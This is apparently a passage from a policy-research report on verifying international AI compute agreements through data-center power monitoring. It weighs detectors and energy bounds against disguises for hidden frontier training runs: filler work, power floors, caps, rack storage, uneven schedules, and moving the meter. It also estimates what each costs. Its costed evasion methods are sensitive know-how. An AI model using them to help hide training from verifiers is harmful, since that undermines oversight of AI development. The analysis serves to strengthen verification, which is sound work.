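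The classifier did worst against two families of disguises whose designer could study its inner workings. When one family was left out of the classifier's training data, the classifier detected it 43% of the time on average; for the other family, the figure was 87%. Rahman and Tajdari call such access a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer stealing the detector from the government.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, argues that the normal assumption should be that the cheater knows the detector. States that distrust each other would insist on inspecting the detector before accepting it, so the cheater would know how it works without stealing anything. This is a strong objection, and it makes the lower figures more relevant than the 98.2%. The cadence study already assumes a cheater who knows the detector, but its disguises came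 from a fixed list and nobody optimised them against the tracker. The reply also points out that high costs mainly deter people with economic motives, while others "can pay and they can wait".

Rahman and Tajdari assume that future chips will protect and sign their readings, which rules out forged telemetry. Even then, a measurement outside the chip may catch some disguises that telemetry misses. The researchers connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and found that several disguises kept its CPU unusually busy. The rest of the computer, excluding the GPU, then drew 180 to 230 W, compared with 68 to 80 W during ordinary work. The GPU's own sensors couldn't measure this extra power.

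### Comparing power with declared work

The detectors so far look for signs of training. Scher and Thiergart proposed that inspectors instead record the power draw of permitted work and later flag anything that departs from it. A cheater would then have to imitate the power draw of that work, not just remove the signs of training.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200, again with a current probe. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training with a 168-million-parameter model. The detector learned only from idling and inference, with no examples of training or disguises.

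It still flagged at least 99.9% of windows in each of five classes of disguise, including irregular timing and power caps. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But most of that time was idling and less than half an hour was inference, so the false alarm rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

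The check depends on a clean reference recording. When Kimpson mixed a small share of training into the recording that sets the alarm threshold, the detector missed training that ran alongside declared inference. It also raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong. An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, the detector missed all 188 episodes because a declared workload was included in the recording that sets the threshold but left out of the one used to define normal activity.

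To guard against this, Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and spread them over several sessions. With a reference from a single session, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. Inspectors should also periodically test the detector on known examples of training that closely resemble the declared work. Ordinary training is so easy to recognise that a damaged detector can pass a test that uses it and still miss a disguised run.

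A classifier can instead learn to recognise training from examples recorded elsewhere. Kimpson rebuilt the classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had trained on disguises and applied it to his recordings. It detected training that ran alongside inference, but it also classified all the declared prompt processing as training.

A real data center serves many models, and demand changes throughout the day, so its reference would have to cover far more than one small model on one chip. But if inspectors have such a reference, a power profile that is too flat could also set off an alarm.

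## What the extra energy and equipment reveal to an observer

Flattening removes a training run's rhythm from the power profile but may leave other evidence. Filler work and power floors use extra energy, and an inspector can find a battery. A constant power draw may look strange in a data center whose operator claims it is answering people's queries.

Verifiers can't yet predict precisely how much energy honest work should use, so they may not notice the extra energy.

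### How much work an energy reading can hide

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by the three researchers who developed the cadence tracker, works out how much hidden computation a power meter can rule out. Their verifier ignores the rhythm and only adds up the total energy. The operator really does the declared work, but may run hidden work on the same chips. A chip draws

*P* = *r* × *F* + *P*₀,

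where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* the energy per operation and *P*₀ the overhead, which the chip draws even when it computes nothing. The meter measures only *P*, so many cheap operations can produce the same reading as a few expensive ones.

The operator has a lot of control over *r*. It depends on the number format, where the chip stores its data, the supply voltage (which rises with clock speed), and the values the chip multiplies. Circuits use energy when bits flip, so multiplying zeros uses little.

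The verifier knows *r* and *P*₀ only within a range, and can raise an alarm only if the total exceeds the most that the declared work could honestly have used. A cheater therefore does the declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the difference on hidden work. The most that fits is

hidden operations = [(*r*high − *r*low) × declared operations + spread in overhead energy] / *r*hidden,

where *r*hidden is the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation.

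The result, β, is the hidden work as a share of declared capacity, which is what the chip could do at its published peak rate in the declared number format. Time sets a second limit. If the declared work takes up a share *h* of capacity, hidden work can use at most 1 − *h* of the time, though it may run in a faster format. β is the smaller of the two limits. More declared work makes the energy used by hidden work easier to conceal but leaves less time for it, so the worst case for the verifier is at an intermediate value of *h*.

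### Measurements on the A100

On NVIDIA's A100, honest work with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The overhead varied by 41 W, including an allowance for meter error. Hidden work with 8-bit integers used as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation, and the A100's published peak rate is twice as high for 8-bit integers as for 16-bit numbers.

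The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. The two limits are then equal:

- energy: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16
- time: 2 × (1 − 0.42) = 1.16

The 0.26 comes from the overhead. A verifier with only the meter and a check on the declared number format therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in 16-bit arithmetic.

The upper limit of 1.16 assumes that every quantity simultaneously takes the value that suits the cheater best. To find out how much a cheater could actually hide, the researchers compared pairs of ten-second runs that used almost the same energy. The honest run multiplied values that take a lot of energy. The cheating run did the same number of multiplications on values that take less, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. The largest hidden load that passed the energy test was 0.41 of capacity,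 so the true limit for this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The upper figure rests on assumptions that favor a cheater who wants to train a model. The hidden operations that used the least energy multiplied zeros, which computes nothing useful. The researchers also don't consider 8-bit integers workable for training a frontier model from scratch. If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, the worst case falls to 0.66.

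Further conditions lower the bound much more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it.

| Condition | Largest hidden share, β |
|---|---|
| The verifier checks the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the chips' clock speed and memory use | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as a realistic piece of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chips stay warm and loaded with data throughout | 0.059 |

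The second row requires the most of the verifier, who needs trusted hardware and the actual data that the operator processed. The two sets of hardware must also use nearly the same energy per operation. The 0.34 figure assumes a gap of 0.05 picojoules per operation. A gap of 0.2, which might occur between different manufacturers' chips, would raise it to 0.54. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2% to 3%, but they didn't cover other models, firmware or cooling.

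It is even harder for the verifier to know the clock speed. If the operator can change it secretly, the energy per operation may vary by a factor of about 1.5, and β stays near 1 even after the verifier has re-run everything. A facility could lock its clocks, a chip could sign its clock readings, or an antenna beside the rack might pick up the frequency, but none of these methods is ready to use.

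The last two rows are mostly assumptions about the cheater. For the third, the researchers ran part of a trained 6.9-billion-parameter language model on real text and found that it used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, five times the energy used to multiply zeros. A cheater might find useful work that uses less energy. The fourth row excludes the low power draw of a cold, empty chip, which is reasonable if the chips are busy the whole time.

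For a frontier run, the difference between these bounds is large. Suppose the reference run trains at 40% of the chips' peak rate. If the strictest bound applied to its cluster, a cheater could hide training at only 15% of the normal pace (0.059/0.4), and the 100-day run would take about 680 days. At 0.66, the hidden training could occupy up to two thirds of the cluster's time. But the measurements come from single A100s, and the researchers give no bound for a whole facility, where the operator can also choose how to spread work among the chips.

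### Would the burned energy stand out?

A power floor adds 8% to a run's energy if it fills shallow dips most of the way, and 39% if it fills deep dips completely. Both increases look small next to the twofold range in energy per operation for honest 16-bit work. A run with the 8% overhead stays within that range if its underlying work uses less than 2.03 picojoules per operation. With the 39% overhead, the limit is 1.58.

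But the bottom of the range comes from multiplying zeros. Multiplying realistic values used almost as much energy as multiplying a pattern designed to flip as many bits as possible. In the paired runs, operations on energy-intensive values used 1.84 picojoules each. Adding 8% brings that to 1.98, and filling the shallow dips completely adds 12%, for a total of 2.06. Both figures are still plausible for honest work. Adding 39% brings it to 2.56, which is too high for honest work.

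The deep-dip overhead would therefore be detectable on an A100 if the verifier knew how many operations the chip had performed. If the verifier could also re-run the declared work at the same clock speed, even an 8% overhead would exceed the 2% to 3% difference between cards. If the clock speed were unknown, the extra factor of 1.5 could hide all of these overheads.

However, a cheater can more easily explain the extra energy by declaring enough inference to account for both the training and the burned power. The verifier compares energy use with the declared inference, not the actual training, so this works until the verifier checks whether the inference really happened. By then the burned energy hardly matters, because the training uses far more. In the reference run with the shallow dip, flattening the profile burns 20 GWh, while the training itself uses 172 GWh. A verifier who can account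 for energy closely enough to notice 20 GWh of unexplained use would also notice the 172 GWh used for training.

Burning power lowers the bound on a cheater's hidden computation because each hidden operation then uses more energy. A 39% overhead would lower the strictest bound from 0.059 to about 0.042, while an 8% overhead would lower it only to 0.055. Storage would barely change the bound, since its losses add an overhead of only 0.8% to 2.5%.

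### A flat load and a daily rhythm

People use chatbots and coding assistants less at night, so a constant power draw fits poorly with running these services. The available load profiles support this, but power draw varies less over the day than one would expect from traffic alone.

*From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) measured the power of A100 and H100 servers running language models, then used the results to simulate a day of operation at a 240-server data center. The requests followed a one-day record of coding traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Power peaked in the afternoon and fell overnight, but the peak was only 19% above the average.

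One reason is that about half of the average load never changes. The simulation assumes that the non-GPU parts of each server draw a constant 1 kW in total. With cooling, this comes to 0.31 MW of the 0.63 MW average. Without this constant part, the peak is about 38% above the average. The simulation also shifts each server's requests by a random amount of time, which probably makes the total load smoother than that of a service whose users all sleep at the same time.

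A large inference service may draw fairly steady power over a few seconds. In the simulation, the standard deviation of power fell from 58% of the mean for one server to 13% for the whole site. It would have fallen to about 4% if the 240 servers had fluctuated independently, so the daily cycle presumably accounts for most of the rest. For the reference run's 83,000 chips, in servers of eight, independent fluctuations would be only about 0.6% of the mean, and a cheater could imitate them by varying the filler slightly at random. Steady power is therefore much weaker evidence of cheating over five minutes than over a week.

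The load could also look too high for an inference site. Wilkins and colleagues put a GPU's draw at 80% to 90% of rated power while it processes a prompt, but only 40% to 60% while it generates text. Their simulated site averaged 53% of what it would have drawn with every GPU at rated power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* adds that inference sites are likely to run at fairly low average utilization, because a busier site serves its users more slowly. The reference run, with a floor that removes the dips, would hold its chips at 80% of rated power day and night.

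An operator could explain a flat, high load by declaring work that nobody is waiting for. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk model evaluation and groups of servers that only process prompts under sustained demand. Both are real uses, so a verifier can't treat every flat load as a violation. But such work leaves inputs and outputs, so a verifier could ask to re-run a sample of it.

A cheater who has declared an ordinary chat service could instead slow the training at night. To match the simulated daily cycle, the site's average power would have to be 84% of its peak. The chips would need to use 16% less power on average if the rest of the building's draw fell in proportion, or 30% less if it stayed constant. At the ratios of power to throughput that Colangelo and colleagues measured on H200s, training would then take 11% to 34% longer, far more than the 3% or so that Meta's filler adds. A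 large company might avoid most of this slowdown by putting a real inference service behind the same meter, but it would need more chips.

### Finding the storage and moving the meter

Large batteries are hard to hide, and xAI's in Memphis are visible from space. But the storage needed to remove a once-a-second power swing fits inside the rack. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of power problems and remedies, describes rack storage as technically mature.

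An inspector inside the building could find the extra equipment, and most proposed agreements would allow inspectors in. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include measurements outside the chip. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technical methods.

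The verifier can also respond to storage by moving the meter. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing it between the storage and the chips, where the power still swings, or on the storage itself. Storage that flattens the load charges and discharges once per iteration, so its own power swings at that rate and by exactly as much as the swing it removes from the supply.

This is straightforward with one battery for the whole site. When the storage sits inside the racks, the verifier needs meters inside them too, and the reference run has about 1,150 racks. But the racks all work in step, so metering a sample would be enough. If hidden training used a tenth of the racks, a random sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one rack used for training. The operator must not be able to predict which racks have meters, or it could run the training on the others.

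Meters so close to the chips may be hard to negotiate. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* cites earlier experiments in which outsiders worked out a model's architecture from a GPU's magnetic field or from the data moving to and from its memory. A state might fear that a rack meter would leak similar secrets about its models. A meter that takes only a few readings per second should reveal much less, and two per second were enough for the cadence tracker in simulation.

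Moving the meter doesn't help against filler or a power floor, because both make the chips themselves draw steady power. Gargiulo and Kulp's fast current probe might still distinguish filler from training, but they didn't test it on smoothed power. A cheater who burns extra power therefore risks discovery through the energy accounts, while one who uses storage risks discovery by a well-placed meter or inspector.

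A power floor may also leave a record in the chips' wear counters. An inspector who found heavy wear at a declared inference site would have reason to ask questions, as long as the operator hadn't tampered with the reading.

### Honest operators smooth their power too

Smoothing equipment is weak evidence of cheating because honest operators also have a reason to install it, which is to protect the grid. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has warned of a "high impact" risk from the power fluctuations of AI training, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* reports that NERC lists GPU-based smoothing and in-rack energy storage among the possible remedies.

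Grid rules for data centers are also becoming stricter. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) describes proposed NERC standards for computing sites of 50 MW or more with high-voltage connections. These would cover a site the size of the reference run's. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM, a regional grid operator, submitted separate proposals to federal regulators in November.

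Much of the equipment will soon come with the racks. Jensen and colleagues expect the next generation of racks to contain substantial energy storage as backup for power failures. If nearly every new rack has storage, an inspector learns almost nothing from finding it.

The grid explanation is more convincing for a declared training site than for one that claims to do only inference, because inference has no regular once-a-second power swing to remove. A high power floor would also waste energy at an inference site, where a chip that generates text at 50% of its rated power would use 60% more energy with an 80% floor. A verifier should therefore pay more attention to how an operator uses the equipment than to whether it is installed. But an agreement may permit fine-tuning or small training runs at an inference site, and the operator could then cite those to justify the smoothing.

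Grid planners may collect records that help a verifier judge such explanations. In its May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, NERC asks planners to obtain each site's expected ramp rates, details of its on-site batteries, and its intended use, including whether it will do training or inference. NERC also asks transmission owners to install continuous recorders, and planners to review a site again if its operator converts it to a significantly different use. These actions are voluntary and apply only in North America, and a government that hides a training run could also file false paperwork. For a private operator, though, a verifier could compare the utility's records with the operator's declaration under the agreement. Large smoothing equipment and steep ramp rates would be hard to reconcile with a declaration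 of inference only.

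## The full bill for a frontier-scale run

Methods of flattening the power profile differ mainly in how much electricity, chip time or equipment they need. Using 2026 prices, we can compare their costs in dollars for the reference run of 83,000 chips over 100 days.

### What electricity and chip time cost

US industrial customers paid an average of 9.64 cents per kWh in August 2026, 7.3% more than a year earlier, according to the *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Commercial customers paid 14.47 cents. At the industrial price, rounded to 10 cents, one GWh costs $100,000.

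The grid has to supply more energy than the chips use. Ardestani and colleagues plan for 300 kW of cooling and other mechanical load per 2.7 MW of computing equipment, and the racks' power supplies lose about 4%. A chip that uses 1 kWh could therefore take about 1.16 kWh from the grid. This overhead raises the energy bill by less than paying the commercial price would.

The price of chip time is much less certain, because large customers negotiate it privately. GMI Cloud, which rents out AI chips, offered GB200s from $8.00 per chip-hour in July 2026, a list price for small customers. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand price of $5.45 in November for a group of recent chips that includes the B200. Contracts are cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives $2.35 in March 2026 for a one-year contract on the older H100, up from $1.70 the previous October.

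An owner pays less for GB200s than any of these prices. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. A 150 MW share is $5.7 billion up front and $135 million a year. Over five years and 83,000 chips, that comes to about $1.75 per chip-hour, before interest and idle time.

At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, the reference run's 199 million chip-hours cost $598 million. The same run would cost about $350 million at the owner's price and $1.6 billion at GMI Cloud's list price.

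Published costs of real runs are of the same order. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training of all the models it released. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the cost of the most expensive run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

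The split between chips and electricity is also realistic. If the whole 150 MW site ran at full load for 100 days, it would use 360 GWh, which would cost $36 million, or 6% of the cost of the run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that energy made up 2% to 6% of the cost of earlier frontier models.

### The bill for each method

Where the table gives a range for the once-a-second swing, the low figure is for the shallow dip and the high figure is for the deep dip, unless noted below. Chip-hour prices normally include electricity, so the energy column covers only the power the operator burns or loses to flatten the profile.

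| Method | Energy | Chip time | Equipment | Total | Share of the run's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler work, dips completely filled | $2.0–5.4M | up to $18M | none | up to $20–23M | up to 3.3–3.9% |
| Power floor, dips completely filled | $2.0–5.4M | not measured | none | $2–5M plus any slowdown | 0.3–0.9% plus any slowdown |
| Power cap at 672 W, shallow dip only | about zero | $150–200M | none | $150–200M | 25–33% |
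| Ten-minute ramps at every stop | $1.6–4.4M | $54–178M | none | $56–182M | 9–30% |
| Full power held through every stop | $3.2–8.8M | none | none | $3–9M | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storage for the fast swing | $0.1–0.4M | none | $6–35M | $6–35M | 1–6% |
| Storage for the stops | $0.3M | none | $25–52M | $25–52M | 4–9% |
| Uneven iterations | none | $480–1,600M | none | $480–1,600M | 81–267% |

The figures come from these calculations:

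- **Filler and floor.** Filling the dips takes 20 GWh or 54 GWh, at $100,000 each. Meta's filler slows training by less than 3%, and 3% of $598 million is $18 million.
- **Cap.** The power-to-throughput ratios that Colangelo and colleagues measured on H200s imply that the run takes a quarter to a third longer.
- **Ramps.** With 24 to 66 restarts a day, the run loses 8.3% to 23% of its throughput. It then takes 9.1% to 30% longer, which costs $54 million to $178 million.
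- **Held power.** The stops take 32 GWh over the run at 24 a day and 88 GWh at 66.
- **Storage.** The equipment prices include installation, for the Stanford design in the first row and an 80 MW grid battery in the second. The $0.3 million covers the grid battery's losses at 24 stops a day.
- **Uneven iterations.** The training overheads that Kimpson and colleagues measured range from 81%, for the second form after retuning, to 267% for the first form.

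A cheater needs to hide both the power swing and the stops. Using filler work and held power would cost at most $23 million to $32 million, or 4% to 5% of the run's cost. If a power floor didn't slow training, using one would reduce this to $5 million to $14 million, but Choukse and colleagues don't report a measurement of the floor's effect on training speed.

The table charges the full price of the storage to a single run. But the estimates of battery wear suggest that a battery for the fast swing loses only about a tenth of its life in one run. An operator who kept using the battery for later runs would pay between $0.6 million and $3.5 million per run.

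### Chip time outweighs electricity

A 1% slowdown costs $6 million, which would buy 60 GWh, more than enough to fill even the deep dips completely. A cheater should therefore almost always waste a little more power rather than slow the run slightly.

Electricity costs little compared with chip time. A GB200 running at Meta's 960 W limit uses less than 10 cents of electricity per hour, while the chip-hour costs $3. Ardestani and colleagues likewise note that honest operators pay far more for data centers and chips than for electricity.

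Filling the deep dips would cost less than a 3% slowdown even at much higher electricity prices. It would cost $7.8 million at the commercial price and $15.7 million at California's average of 29 cents per kilowatt-hour, the highest that EIA lists for the contiguous states.

Power caps are a poor choice for the same reason. Lowering the limit on the reference run's chips from 960 W to 900 W removes only a fifth of the shallow swing. If Meta's projected performance falls evenly between 1,000 W and 900 W, the run would take almost 5% longer and cost nearly $30 million more. Filling the same dips completely would cost $2 million in electricity.

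The slowdown from filler is therefore the most important uncertainty. Meta reports only an upper limit of 3%. Oracle's response time of 5 milliseconds suggests the true figure could be 0.5%. In that case, the slowdown would cost $3 million instead of $18 million, and filler plus held power would cost about $8 million in the cheapest case.

### Compute penalties as delay

A government may care more about time than about money. One way to express a compute penalty as time is to ask how long a cheater with a fixed amount of compute would have to wait for better algorithms to make up for it. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, and the disguise requires a fraction *x* more compute, the wait in years is

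delay = ln(1 + *x*) / ln(*g*).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides a recent estimate of *g*. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then uses that scale to estimate how quickly algorithms improve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the result as about sixfold a year, but uses a more cautious threefold in its own projection. Scher and Thiergart also cite threefold, from an earlier study.

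| Extra compute | Wait at sixfold a year | Wait at threefold a year | Extra time if the reference run continues instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (upper limit for Meta's filler) | 6 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| 10% | 19 days | 32 days | 10 days |
| 25% (predicted for the second uneven form) | 1.5 months | 2.4 months | 0.8 months |
| 81% (second form, retuned) | 4.0 months | 6.5 months | 2.7 months |
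| 93% (second form) | 4.4 months | 7.2 months | 3.1 months |
| 267% (first form) | 8.7 months | 14.2 months | 8.8 months |

The last column shows why waiting is rarely the best response. A cheater who can keep the cluster finishes sooner by extending the run than by waiting, except at the 267% penalty, where the two delays are about equal if progress is sixfold. The conversion is most useful for a cheater who has the chips for a limited time or whose compute budget can't grow.

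It also assumes that the cheater benefits from everyone else's progress. The sixfold rate comes from a period when companies spent billions of dollars on experiments. An agreement that slowed this research, or kept the results secret, would lengthen the wait. Automated research could shorten it, as Scher and Thiergart point out. The scale reduces a model's abilities to one number, so the rate may not apply to the specific ability a cheater wants.

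The 4.4-month delay is about as long as the gap between the best and tenth-best models of late 2025. Ho and colleagues found the top ten models within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year. A company in a close race could therefore lose its lead by using the uneven schedule. A state that had no other way to get the model might accept the delay, especially if the agreement was holding its rivals back.

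### Scarce chips, scarce power and storage already in place

The depth of the dip has little effect on the cost of filler, because the deep dip adds $3.4 million of electricity to a method that may cost $18 million in chip time. Depth matters more for the other two methods, since the deep dip makes storage cost almost three times as much and makes a cap useless.

Chip scarcity matters more. By March 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, according to SemiAnalysis. AI companies reserve clusters of about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s at a time, usually for four or five years. A cheater probably couldn't rent 83,000 chips for an extra three days, let alone an extra three months, so the $3 price understates the value of lost chip time. At $8 per chip-hour, a 3% slowdown costs $48 million, while the electricity for the shallow dips still costs $2 million.

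If power is scarce, filler and floors are less of a problem than they seem, because they raise the average draw but not the peak and so don't require a larger grid connection. Without storage, the operator couldn't have used the spare power in the dips to run more chips.

Storage could pay for itself within one run at a site that is short of power but not of chips. Smoothing the shallow dip lowers the peak by 8.4 MW. The site needs about 1.8 kW per chip, including cooling and networks, so the same connection could then supply about 4,600 more chips, or 5.6% more. At $3 per chip-hour, their output over 100 days is worth $33 million, compared with $6 million to $13 million for the storage. The operator would also have to buy the extra chips.

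The bill is lowest where the operator has already installed storage for the grid, because the cheater then pays only for the energy losses and for holding power through the stops. With 24 stops a day, that comes to about $3.5 million, or 0.6% of the run's cost. This estimate assumes that equipment built to a utility's standard can flatten the load enough to deceive a verifier, which nobody has tested.

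### A run of 10^26 operations

The reference run may be larger than a cheater needs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train.

Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars with a simple formula:

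cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

They use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for the H800, a version of the H100. Ardestani and colleagues rate the performance of a GB200 at 960 W as 2.4 times that of an H100. At 40% utilization, 10^26 operations then take 29 million GB200-hours and cost $88 million. The reference run would perform almost seven times as many operations.

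The cost could be higher if much of the computation is reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Denain and Wu assume much lower utilization for this stage because it consists largely of inference. If a quarter of the operations ran at 10% utilization, the cost of the run would rise to about $154 million. But this stage might need less disguise at a site that has declared that it runs inference.

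At the simpler $88 million, the cheater can spread the work over 100 days or finish it quickly on the whole cluster. The arrangement changes the price of hiding it:

| Flattening cost for 10^26 operations | 12,200 chips for 100 days | 83,000 chips for 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Filler slowdown of 3% | $2.6M | $2.6M |
| Electricity to fill the dips | $0.3–0.8M | $0.3–0.8M |
| Power held through the stops | $0.07M | $0.5M |
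| Installed storage for the fast swing | $0.9–5.1M | $6–35M |

Filler costs the same for a short run on a large cluster as for a long run on a small one, because its price depends on chip-hours. Storage has to match the size of the power swing, which is bigger on the large cluster, so there it could cost up to 40% as much as the training itself. Stops are also cheaper to hide on the small cluster, because it fails less often and each failure affects fewer chips. A cheater would do better with a long run on the small cluster, provided the extra weeks of exposure don't matter.

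The small run's one disadvantage is that the operator couldn't use the utility's limit to justify smoothing equipment. With the shallow dip, the run's 1 Hz oscillation would be about 2 MW, well within the 10 MW that Southern Company allows.

Smaller runs also raise a wider problem for verification. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that Kaplan's figure is a problem for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since a dangerous model may soon need fewer chips than the monitored sites contain. A reply notes that the figure covers most of the models and that the strongest may have used more. Even so, the concern applies to any fixed threshold. MIRI's draft treaty would ban runs above 10^24 operations. At these rates, a run at that limit takes about 120 chips for 100 days and costs $0.9 million. Disguising it costs less than a typical engineer's salary, and its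 power swing is a small part of a large site's load.

### Who would be deterred?

The largest AI companies could easily pay the $23 million for filler and held power. Anthropic's computing bill came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about $4.6 million an hour, so $23 million equals five hours of its spending. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

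Such a company could also afford the uneven schedule. An 81% training overhead adds $484 million, or about four and a half days of Anthropic's compute spending. Final training runs are also a small part of what developers spend. Denain and Wu estimate that they made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Using 93% more compute for the final runs would have raised that budget by only 9%.

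Smaller developers have less money to absorb the overhead. Over comparable twelve-month periods, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on research and development compute. Neither could afford the reference run. MiniMax could barely afford an $88 million run of 10^26 operations, even with a 4% surcharge. With an 81% overhead, the same run would cost $159 million, more than MiniMax spent on all its research and development compute.

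For a state, the cost of the cluster is a better comparison than an annual budget. A government that built a site like the reference run's would spend about $5.7 billion at Epoch AI's prices. Filler and held power cost at most 0.6% of that, and the uneven schedule at 81% costs 8.5%. A state that seized an existing cluster would spend even less money and would mainly lose time. For comparison, companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, according to Epoch AI.

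If filler, a floor or storage works, there is therefore a strong case that cost deters nobody. A 4% surcharge would change the decision only for a cheater who valued the model at between $598 million and $621 million. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that a modest meter makes hidden training "both detectable and expensive", but the expense they measured comes from changing the schedule. They list power electronics, wear and energy losses as costs of storage but don't price them. At the prices used here, those costs come to between 1% and 6% of the cost of the run.

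The opposite case depends on the verifier blocking these cheaper methods, for instance by putting meters between the storage and the chips and checking that the declared work took place. If the cheater can then use only the uneven schedule, they need roughly twice the compute and could still be caught. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the verifier caught 87% of such runs within a day.

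The expected loss from being discovered can far exceed the cost of flattening. If the cheater stood to lose only the $598 million run, a 4% chance of discovery would mean an expected loss equal to the cost of flattening with filler. If the cheater also stood to lose the racks, worth $4.3 billion, the total would be $4.9 billion, and an 87% chance of discovery would mean an expected loss of about $4.3 billion. That would probably be prohibitive for a company with shareholders and a legal business to protect, but it might not be for a state that expects no serious penalty. A higher electricity bill would make no difference to such a state.
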